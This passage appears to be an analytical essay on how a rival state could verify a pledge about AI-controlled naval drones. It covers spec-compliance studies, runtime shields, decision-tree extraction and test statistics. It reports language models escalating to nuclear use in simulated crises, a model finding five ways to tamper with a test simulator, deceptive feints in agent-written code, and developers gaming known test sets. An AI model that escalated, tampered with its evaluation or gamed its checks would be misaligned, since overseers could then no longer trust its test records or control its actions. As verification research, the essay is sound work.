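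Newer models follow their specification better on everyday questions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. None of the prompts tried to trick the model, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the scores don't weight prompts by importance. The grader was a capable model that had the whole specification, but its verdicts were more accurate when Guo and Wolfe also gave it a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt.

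Some models follow their written rules less often under adversarial pressure. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote four tests for each rule they extracted from a text, ranging from a plain request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o's overall compliance score fell by 21 points between the plain request and the adversarial one, while the scores of two Claude models hardly changed. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints, the rules phrased with words such as "must", in 58 of 160 tests. One Claude model broke Anthropic's hard constraints in 3 of 87 tests, and the other in none of 88. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, took only the plain and adversarial tests. It broke OpenAI's hard constraints 31.7 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o on the same tests.

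These failure rates are uncertain, and parts of the method inflate them. Rhodes and Singer's method tends to drop qualifications such as "unless the user asks", so a model can fail a test without breaking the original rule. They also left out 88 rules about prohibited content, which leading models tend to follow most reliably. The rates also depend on which model judges the answers. Models from three companies graded a sample of GPT-4o's answers and put its rate of hard violations at 22.5, 35 and 42.5 percent. The judges nearly always agreed on which models complied more, so B could use such a test to compare two versions of A's system but shouldn't rely on the percentage. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution, and GPT-5.5 predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The best current systems therefore probably follow their texts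 more closely than these figures suggest.

Language models answering questions are a poor guide to how often a drone would fail, but keeping the pledge would require far better compliance than any of those models has shown. If A's drones kept the pledge in 99.9 percent of tense encounters, the chance of at least one breach over 1,000 such encounters would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

A good score wouldn't prove that A had used the text in training. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Anthropic's constitution than on the specification its own developer wrote for it. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same 12.3-point difference, though its developer, Meta, wrote neither document. Rhodes and Singer conclude that the constitution is easier to satisfy, and they found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's text better than anyone else's. If A wrote an undemanding specification,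 its drones could score well without having been trained on it. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance may lead developers to use vague wording or leave out whatever is hard to achieve.

### What "fired upon" leaves open

A network returns a score for every action whatever readings it receives, even in cases that a written specification leaves undecided. If A and B have not agreed on a case, the weights still determine how the system acts in it, possibly without anyone in A having thought about it.

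A warship locks its fire-control radar on a target to aim, and sometimes just to intimidate. On the plainest reading of the pledge, a drone that has been locked on to must not fire, because nobody has fired on it. A's admirals might reply that a drone that waits for the missile would be lost. If the hostile ships in A's simulator always fired within two seconds of locking on, because this was the easiest behaviour to program, training would never have penalised a network that fires after three seconds of lock. B's frigate might hold its lock for a minute as a warning, and a drone running that network would fire first.

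How the drone responds to a warning shot may depend on a number that few people have seen. The engineer had to define when a simulated vessel counts as having fired on the drone, and may have chosen a shell passing within 200 metres. Under that scoring rule, a shell that lands 300 metres ahead is not an attack. But its flash and bang are much the same as those of a closer shot, and if hardly any simulated shots missed so widely, training would have done little to make the network treat them differently. The drone might well return fire, even though A's own definition does not count the shot as an attack.

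An attack on an ally raises the question of who has to be fired upon: the drone, any of A's forces, or a third state that A has promised to defend. If no ally ever appeared in the simulated patrols, the training contained no information about this case. What the drone does when B shells an allied tanker two kilometres away will then depend on which training scenes its readings happen to resemble.

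The attack on the tanker can also bring two clauses of the specification into conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, treat each rule as a condition P and a required behaviour Q. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if

there is a situation s in which P₁ and P₂ both hold, and no behaviour satisfies both Q₁ and Q₂

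Suppose A's specification also requires the drones to stop any attack on a ship they are escorting. If B attacks the tanker while a drone is escorting it, and only gunfire can stop the attack, one rule requires the drone to fire and the other forbids it. Xie and colleagues used a language model to look for such conflicts among 405 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. The model reported 13, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a rule against changing anything the user didn't ask to change conflicted with a rule that code should run without errors.

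Testing the model can miss this kind of fault. If every version of A's drones resolved the conflict by firing, B's testers would see consistent behaviour and might never notice that the text also forbade firing. Reading the text is cheaper than testing, at about $11 for each confirmed inconsistency, and A would not have to reveal any weights.

### Rules, standards and what B can do with them

More precise wording would settle some of these cases but would have drawbacks. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which names the facts that decide a case, from a standard, which leaves room for judgement. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds that the constitution consists mostly of broad standards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised the earlier version on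 similar grounds, because Claude determines how to balance competing principles and the text doesn't specify the intended behaviour when they conflict.

In a pledge between rivals, a standard such as "responds only to hostile acts" would leave it to the network to classify a radar lock as hostile or not. A rule could instead allow the drone to fire only if a projectile has hit it or passed within 100 metres in the last thirty seconds. B could check this, but the rule would forbid shooting at the drifting mine, and would prevent a drone from firing at a missile until the missile was about to hit. A and B would probably need a rule together with a list of decided cases. OpenAI's document contains worked examples, and Xie and colleagues found that these often resolve apparent conflicts between rules.

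The agreed wording would also have to describe what the drone does. Rhodes and Singer found that 68 percent of the obligations in the developers' specifications were ones an AI system could keep or break in a single response or action. The figure for financial conduct regulation was only 25 percent, because most regulation binds firms. Treaties bind states in much the same way. An engineer could not train or test a drone against the clause "A shall ensure that its drones act with restraint," because it states A's duty without specifying what the drone should do.

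A specification is most useful in negotiation. B's diplomats can ask A to count a shell at 300 metres as a warning, or to add that a radar lock alone never justifies firing, and both parliaments can understand the change. The diplomats could not bargain over individual weights in the network. Once the two sides have agreed on the radar rule, B's engineers can test it by simulating a frigate that holds its lock for a full minute without shooting and seeing whether A's network fires. Some researchers want to go further and turn the specification into code that runs on the drone.

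A published text also helps outsiders interpret an incident. In a conversation published by Lawfare, a speaker involved in Claude's training said that without the constitution people can't always tell whether bad behaviour was intended or a mistake in training. Using the text this way assumes that it is sincere. If A secretly trained its drones to shoot first in a crisis, it could afterwards point to its peaceful specification and blame the difficulty of training. As Chan notes, a published specification is unlikely to mention a secret loyalty.

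B must also check that the specification covers the system it is worried about. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies to its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A rival that used the document to predict how a military version would behave might be reading about a different model. A's specification should therefore list the drones and software versions it covers and require A to tell B when it retrains them. If B then showed that a listed version fires after three seconds of radar lock, A would have to retrain it, ground it or admit that the pledge never covered radar locks.

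## Can the specification itself be made to run?

A's engineers can write a rule such as "a radar lock alone never justifies firing" as code that runs on the drone, instead of training the network to follow it. B then reads the same code that the drone runs. They could place the code between the network and the gun, replace the network with a copy simple enough to read, or have a language model write the whole policy as a program.

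### A guard between the network and the gun

A guard is a small program that replaces the network's chosen action with another if a rule forbids it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this a shield and shows how to construct one automatically from a formal rule and a rough model of the environment.

Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A's pledge might become

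always (fire → the detector has registered a shot in the last 30 seconds)

where the arrow means "only if". Such rules can also cover several steps at once. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action three times in a row, which A could adapt to limit how long its drones return fire.

The model of the environment lists the observations that could follow each action. The computer treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks any observation the model allows and the drone picks an action. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment could force a breach whatever the drone did, until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

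Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres a second can flow in. Opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 100, so the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93, even though the tank still has room. The whole game has only 602 states.

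The rule about firing needs no such planning, because the drone can always choose not to fire. With ten choices a second, the guard could be a counter that jumps to 300 when the detector registers a shot, drops by one at each choice, and blocks the gun while it is at zero. Planning matters more for a rule about approaching ships. Suppose the drones must stay 500 metres from B's vessels, a drone needs four seconds to turn away, and the gap can close at up to 50 metres a second. The guard then has to start the turn at 700 metres. The guarantee no longer holds if B buys a patrol boat faster than the model allows for.

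With the counter in place, B no longer has to understand the network. A "fire" command reaches the gun only when the counter is above zero, whatever the weights, the temperature or the random draw. The work of building a shield depends on the rule and the rough model, not on the size of the network. A can keep its weights secret and retrain them as often as it likes. B still has to read the guard's code and confirm that nothing else on the drone can operate the gun and that the drones at sea carry the same guard.

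But the guard's guarantee holds only if the detector that reports "fired upon" is right. Suppose the network would fire in one peaceful encounter out of 1,000, and the detector falsely reports a shot equally often. If the two errors are unrelated, they coincide in one encounter in a million. If sunlight on a wheelhouse window causes both, they coincide in one in 1,000, and the guard has prevented nothing. The detector should therefore work differently from the network, perhaps by listening for the shock wave of a passing shell. If the detector is a neural network, B has to examine weights again, though verification tools work best on networks with few inputs and a yes-or-no output.

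A simple detector also can't identify who fired. If one of A's own shore batteries fired a shell past the drone, the drone would be allowed to use its gun for thirty seconds. B's lawyers might want the code to require that the shot came from the vessel the drone is aiming at, which would take a better sensor. A's admirals would worry that the detector could miss a shot and leave the drone unable to defend itself.

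The guard also leaves the forbidden behaviour in the weights. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to train a network behind a guard that corrects its choices. Training can penalise the network for each blocked action, or give it the reward that the substitute action earned. Either way, the finished network may still propose forbidden actions, so the guard has to stay on after training. A's network might try to fire first in every tense encounter without anyone outside noticing. On the eve of a war, A could delete the guard in a minute and have a fleet ready to attack. A could also keep a second set of weights in reserve, so B faces some risk of a sudden switch under any arrangement, but deleting a guard is about the easiest way to make one.

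### Copying the network into a decision tree

A policy written as a decision tree can be read in full. The tree consists of yes-or-no questions about the readings, such as "is the vessel closer than 400 metres?", and each sequence of answers leads to an action. B could check the pledge by listing every route that ends in "fire" and confirming that each one requires a yes to "has the detector registered a shot in the last 30 seconds?".

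Good trees are hard to train directly, so engineers usually train a network first and copy it. The obvious way is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recordings. But the tree makes small mistakes, and these lead it into situations that the network never reached, for which it has no examples. VIPER, the method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, corrects for this:

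1. The trained network plays several games, and the program records each situation and the network's action.
2. The program works out how much is at stake in each situation.
3. It draws a training set from the records, picking situations in proportion to the stakes, and fits a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
4. The tree plays the next games. For each situation it reaches, the program looks up what the network would have done and adds the answer to the records.
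5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the tree that performs best.

The stakes in a situation are

expected score after the network's own action − expected score after the worst action

On an empty sea, the best and worst actions might be worth 50 and 49 points, a difference of 1. Near a patrol boat with a nervous crew, holding course might be worth 50 and firing −50, a difference of 100. The second situation would then appear in the training set 100 times as often, so the tree would use more of its questions where mistakes matter most. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions together), while the same procedure without this weighting needed 7,967.

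| Task | Readings | Nodes | Score of tree and network | What Bastani and colleagues proved about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 4 | 3 | 200 and 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Simplified Pong | 5 | 31 | 250 and 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | 21 and 21 | Small errors in the readings don't change its action, at five sample points |
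| Simulated running robot | 17 | 9,757 | 4,014 and 4,189 | Nothing |

The most instructive result for B is the repair of the tree that plays simplified Pong. The tree had earned the maximum score in 50 test games, but the verifier found that when the ball starts near the edge, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network handled this case correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree and ran the verifier again, which proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. They could do this because they had exact equations for the ball's movement. Nobody has such equations for how a frightened captain will behave. The proof about the pole also relies on simplified physics.

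The robot's tree scored only 4 percent less than the network, but no one could understand all 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER on these grounds, since anyone can trace the rules behind a single action but a deep tree is too large for a person to work through. Size matters less for a pledge about one action. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 endpoints, and a computer could check every route to "fire" in a fraction of a second. This check doesn't depend on the number of possible sensor readings, which ruled out exhaustive testing.

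Trees have more trouble with complicated tasks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, copied expert networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. The copies almost always matched the experts on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe. A larger tree might still solve it, since the trees tested had at most 256 endpoints and only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games.

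Kohler and colleagues also found that a simpler policy need not score lower. In their version of Pong, which is described by 20 numbers, the most complex policies failed where simpler ones succeeded. The best compromise between simplicity and score was a tree in Pong but a small network in a lunar-landing task, so A would have to test which kind of policy suits its drones. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to do this by copying a network into a tree, cutting off branches step by step, and measuring the score after each cut.

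All these trees take named quantities as input, such as the position and speed of a ball. A drone's input is a camera image, and B would learn nothing from a tree that tested the brightness of pixel 40,212. Recent methods for readable policies therefore first use a neural network to find the objects in the image. A's tree might then test whether the vessel's gun is uncovered, but the answer would come from a network that B cannot read. If that network also determines whether somebody has fired, checking every route to "fire" proves only that the drone acts in line with what the network reports, which may be wrong.

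B should also ask whether the tree or the network is flying the drone. Researchers often use a tree only to explain a network that continues to run, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Such a tree is another description of the network, and it could match the network's actions in 99.9 percent of recorded situations but still differ in one where the network fires first.

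### Letting a language model write the policy

A language model can also write a policy as ordinary source code, without needing an existing network to copy. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose this for program games in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, because they consider it impractical to feed one network's weights into another. There would be a very large number of inputs, and if each network took the other's weights as input, both would have to keep growing without end. Different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour, because reordering the units in a layer rearranges the weights without changing what the network does. Even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders.

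Crayton's language model has since handled such reordering, though only in tiny networks. Lin and colleagues instead had OpenAI's o4-mini read one player's program and write a good response to it. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome almost at once. In a grid game where two agents must collect food together, results varied widely and some programs crashed. Neither player could gain by cheating in any of these games, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work between rivals.

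*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied players with conflicting interests. Two agents, both running the open model Kimi K2, wrote Python programs that played ten turns of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the encounter between A's drones and B's defence system. Each program could read the other's code while it ran. The agents then read each other's code, wrote new programs and played again, for ten rounds in all. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

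All three kinds of agent generally earned most against the cooperative kind. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents protected themselves mainly by writing defences against the opponent's previous program. A language model classified the programs, and by its labels only the deceptive agents regularly wrote feints, meaning code intended mainly to mislead. A state reading a rival's source code should expect to find some feints in it.

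Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mixture. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues found in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain more cooperation the more they know about each other. But in the experiments with Kimi K2, where the code was fully open, the outcome still depended on the game and on what the agents were instructed to do.

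The programs read the opponent's code most in the first round and less and less after that. In later rounds, the agents mostly adapted between rounds to what they had seen. States would probably work the same way. B's engineers would study each new release of A's program on shore and adjust their own, and neither side's machines would have to read the other's code during an encounter.

It matters to B how well language models understand such programs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with a question that closely resembles A's pledge. They took 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten turns against an opponent that always cooperates. The naval equivalent is whether the program ever fires first on a ship that never fires. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 percent of the programs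 after the researchers removed comments and informative names, and for 84 percent after they replaced every name with a random string. Programs that use random draws were harder to judge.

An error rate of 12 percent is far too high for a decision about war, although these models are from 2025 and newer ones would probably do better. But B would not have to rely on a model's answer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers by running the programs, and for many programs an automatic prover could extend the answer to games of any length. The two researchers leave open whether code that language models write can generally be proved correct by machine in this way.

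### Would a readable policy lose the fight?

A's air force might object that it trains networks because readable policies perform worse in combat. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) argues that decision trees and state machines are easy to build and interpret but cannot cover every situation in a dogfight, because small changes in position and speed can have complicated effects. On this view, A would publish a readable program for easy patrols and keep a network for the hard decisions, which are the ones B worries about.

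Readable code can do well in small games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports results for programs that a language model wrote to play repeated rock-paper-scissors and a simplified form of poker. On a score that combines average and worst results, the best programs reached 122 in rock-paper-scissors and 45 in poker, while policies from a standard method for training neural networks scored −532 and −45. The strongest rock-paper-scissors program contains 32 separate predictors, whose votes are weighted by the fifth power of their recent success. Anyone can read its commented code, but they would practically have to run it to know its next move. B could still check whether the code contains a forbidden move.

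*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) had language models write code for ten agents that gather apples and can knock one another out of the game with a beam. The best programs collected six times as much as a simple learning algorithm. When the models received only the score of their last attempt, they tended to write elaborate combat routines. When they also received measures of equality and peace, they wrote code that divided the territory among the agents and never attacked. An inspector could see that difference in the code without running it.

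Gallego also found that such programs can tamper with the simulator used to test them. When told to cheat, Claude Opus 4.6 found five ways for a policy to do this, which raised the policy's measured reward by up to 59 times. If B's engineers run A's program in a simulator, they should make sure it can only choose actions.

None of this proves the air force wrong. Gallego's programs had complete information about the game, and the learning algorithm they beat was basic. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether their method would work in games with far more to observe, such as StarCraft. Dogfights between real aircraft are harder still, and networks have the best record in them.

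But A's pledge doesn't require readable tactics. Pledges between states usually forbid only a few acts, and this one forbids a single act unless one condition is met. A network can fly the drone, track vessels and decide when to withdraw, while a guard or a small decision tree with a few inputs controls the gun. A would lose the fights in which shooting first would have helped, but it accepted those losses when it made the pledge. The guard would add only the losses in fights where its detector misses a shot.

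This division of labour is harder to arrange when a pledge doesn't name a specific act. If A promised that its drones would "avoid escalation", the promise would cover how they approach, follow and crowd a ship, and each of these would need its own rule, like the 500-metre limit. With enough rules, the guard would control much of the drone's flying, and the air force's objection would apply again.

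A language model that advises commanders is harder to constrain because its output is text. A short program could delete any proposed target within a kilometre of a listed hospital, but recognising advice to strike too early would take another language model, and B couldn't interpret that model's weights either.

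## What do records of past tests show about conduct in a crisis?

Even if B can't interpret the weights of A's drones, or of the language model that advises A's commanders, it can ask what these systems have done so far. Suppose A hands over a log of 10,000 tests in which a drone had to choose an action in a peaceful situation, and it never fired. B's conclusions from the log depend on a short calculation and on two assumptions that are likely to be false in a crisis.

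### How much a clean record proves

Let p be the chance that the drone fires in one peaceful test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without firing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

B can't observe p, but it can rule out values that would have made a clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent, so the largest p that B can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

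Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This result is known as the rule of three. With 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on p is 3 in 10,000. A's log is therefore compatible with a drone that fires without provocation 300 times in a million decisions. A drone that makes ten decisions a second reaches a million in about 28 hours.

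The drone may be far safer than that, but A can't prove it with this log. To lower the bound to one in a million, A would need three million clean tests. A single failure among them would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even with no failures, the 3/n bound allows a 5 percent chance that a drone failing at that rate would produce a clean record, which B might find too high for a question of war. Reducing that chance to 1 in 1,000 would raise the bound to 6.9/n.

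B should also ask what A counts as a test. After 28 hours of flight, A could truthfully report a million clean decisions, but decisions a tenth of a second apart concern almost the same scene. If a peaceful encounter lasts five minutes, the million decisions come from only 333 encounters. Counting each encounter as one test gives a bound of about 0.9 percent per encounter. Flight tests of real aircraft include even fewer encounters. If nothing went wrong in the 27 intercepts that the X-62 flew in April 2026, the bound would still be about 10 percent per intercept.

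### Why a crisis is unlike the tests

A simulator can produce millions of encounters with little effort, so A could probably run as many tests as B asked for. It is harder to establish whether the rule applies, because the rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the drones will meet and that each test's outcome is independent of the others.

Most patrols are uneventful, so a random sample of them includes few encounters like those in a crisis. Suppose one peaceful encounter in 1,000 is tense, with warning shots, jammed radios and frigates that lock their radars onto the drones. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would include about ten of these. If the drones fired in none of them, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 percent on how often they fire in tense encounters (the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few tests). The same log can therefore show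 that the drones fire in at most 3 in 10,000 peaceful encounters overall, but they could still fire in a quarter of the tense ones, which make up nearly all encounters once a crisis begins.

A can add more tense encounters to its tests, but only ones that somebody thinks of, and in a crisis B's captains will follow orders that nobody has written yet. If no simulated frigate ever holds a radar lock for a minute, A won't learn how the drones respond to a lock that long, even from a million encounters.

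The tests also share a simulator, so its mistakes affect every run. If it renders sunlight on water badly, the millionth run adds almost nothing to what A knows about glare. The drones at sea have a similar problem because they all run the same weights. If haze and a low sun make one drone mistake glare for gunfire, a second drone with much the same view will probably do the same. Human pilots misjudge things too, but twenty of them would rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Stray shots from a whole patrol in one afternoon would look like an attack, even though the same number spread over several years might each be explained as a malfunction.

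### Language models in simulated crises

States seldom publish test records for armed drones, but researchers have tested language models in many simulated crises. The results are most relevant to systems that advise commanders, since a drone's network doesn't take written instructions. They also show how well a test record from one set of conditions predicts behaviour in another.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is one of the earliest such studies. In each run, eight invented nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs for each. All five models escalated to some degree,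 and in some runs the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, with no predictable pattern.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear action in 30 runs each, but with so few runs, the chance of a nuclear action in either model's next run could still have been almost 10 percent. Nuclear actions made up about 7 percent of those taken by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. All these models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows B how little it may learn about one version from the record of another with nearly the same name.

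A test record may not predict how even the same weights will behave if the configuration changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm scenario with a small open model, Mistral 7B. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to consider how to de-escalate. This more than halved the model's average escalation score, and nuclear actions, already rare, did not occur in ten runs. Lowering the temperature reduced the score by nearly as much.

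Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users without technical training can control the models' tendency to escalate. This may reassure A's commanders, but B has less reason to be reassured, since A can delete 50 words of restraining instructions as easily as it can add them.

A language model's military advice can change when a question is reworded, even if the question's meaning stays the same. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models as advisers to an American president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words, and the researchers scored how much pairs of answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. All five models gave inconsistent advice, and some pairs of answers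 had almost nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording the question could change the advice more than random sampling did.

#### Deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions formed a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which counted as 1,000 points. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

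In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seemed almost too peaceful. Its median peak on the ladder was 175, which is nuclear posturing without any use of weapons, and it lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won 75 percent of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Whatever the cause, a rival that had seen only the first group of games would have been badly wrong about the second.

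Gemini made this error against GPT-5.2 in a game about the survival of a regime. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the 19th it chose a broad nuclear campaign, which one of the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. That evidence came from the same opponent in the same crisis, so it was more directly relevant than any test log A could give B.

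In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them 70 percent of the time at middle levels. Anyone who judged Claude's pledges by its conduct in minor incidents would have trusted them far too much in a serious one. Claude stopped short of all-out nuclear war in all 14 of its appearances (a game against itself counts as two), and Payne suspects that it learned this limit in training. But with only 14 appearances, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of all-out nuclear war is still about 19 percent.

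#### The state it advises and the language it reasons in

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

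In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them far more often. The share of answers recommending either ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM.

These averages are fairly precise because they draw on so many answers, but they are a poor guide to any single decision. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent of them, some of a model's five answers were nuclear and the rest were not. A log with one answer per situation would not show this variation. Good conduct in one area also did not guarantee good conduct in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

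The models also chose nuclear options much more often when advising some states than others. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate. B should therefore ask for a record in which the model advises A. The study is also limited because the models chose from a fixed list in a single step and couldn't negotiate or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19 percent of the time.

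The prompts in these tests were all in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in four languages on the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch is certain to win and the other side cannot retaliate. Claude models launched much less often in Japanese than in English, and so did Gemini Pro 3.1 when it was already winning. The language the model reasoned in mattered most. With the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included moral concerns about a launch, which were absent from the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

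Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Someone who had tested Claude only with the direct question would have recorded refusals and might have taken them for a firm disposition.

The table collects the largest shifts in these studies.

| Study | Model | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
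| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral 7B | Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | Average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral 7B | Prompt asked for thoughts on de-escalation | Average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 |
| Payne | GPT-5.2 | Scenario had a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons rose from 17% to 100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Average of eight models | Model advised North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threats and use rose from 10% to 31% of answers |
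| Jensen and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompt said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike | Nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points |
| Touchent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt in Japanese instead of English, with the two sides level | Launches fell from 93% to 17% |
| Touchent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt told the model to reason in English, with its side already winning | Launches rose from 40% to 93% |

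Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, used nuclear weapons in 17 or 100 percent of Payne's games depending on the deadline, and launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs in every condition. These figures are compatible because the set-ups differ greatly, and Touchent's removes every practical reason not to launch. But a state that wanted to reassure its neighbour could publish only the first figure without lying.

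### When the developer knows the test

The rule of three and its formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, also assume that the weights are fixed before the tests are drawn. If A knows the tests before it chooses a network, it may be able to produce a clean record whatever the value of p.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could earn a certificate for more than 99 percent accuracy on a test set its developer knew, yet score less than 30 percent on fresh cases of the same kind. Proof that the certified model is the one in use does not help, because the certified model itself fails on the fresh cases. The researchers examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Their main experiments used decision trees, and their results for neural networks are preliminary, but the objection to known tests applies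 to any kind of model.

Their remedy is to fix the model first and then test it on data that is independent of it. Applied to A and B, it has three steps:

1. A fixes its network by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a value that would expose any later swap.
2. Only then does B draw the test cases, at random from the situations that matter, and independently of both the network and the data A trained it on.
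3. A proves how the fixed network performed on those cases. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the weights.

Luck and colleagues also work out how many cases the auditor needs. With n cases, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a δ of two percentage points, this is below one in 1,000. Halving δ takes four times as many cases. A two-point margin may be acceptable for a model that handles insurance claims, the paper's own example, but not for a drone that must practically never fire first. B would do better to accept only a record with no failures. At the same level of confidence, 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.07 percent on the failure rate.

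The test cases lose much of their value once A has seen them. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing a test set after the developer has learned much of it, so B needs new cases each time A retrains its drones. B should also count A's attempts, because a bad network can pass by luck. If each bad network has a 5 percent chance of passing and A submits 20 of them, each facing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

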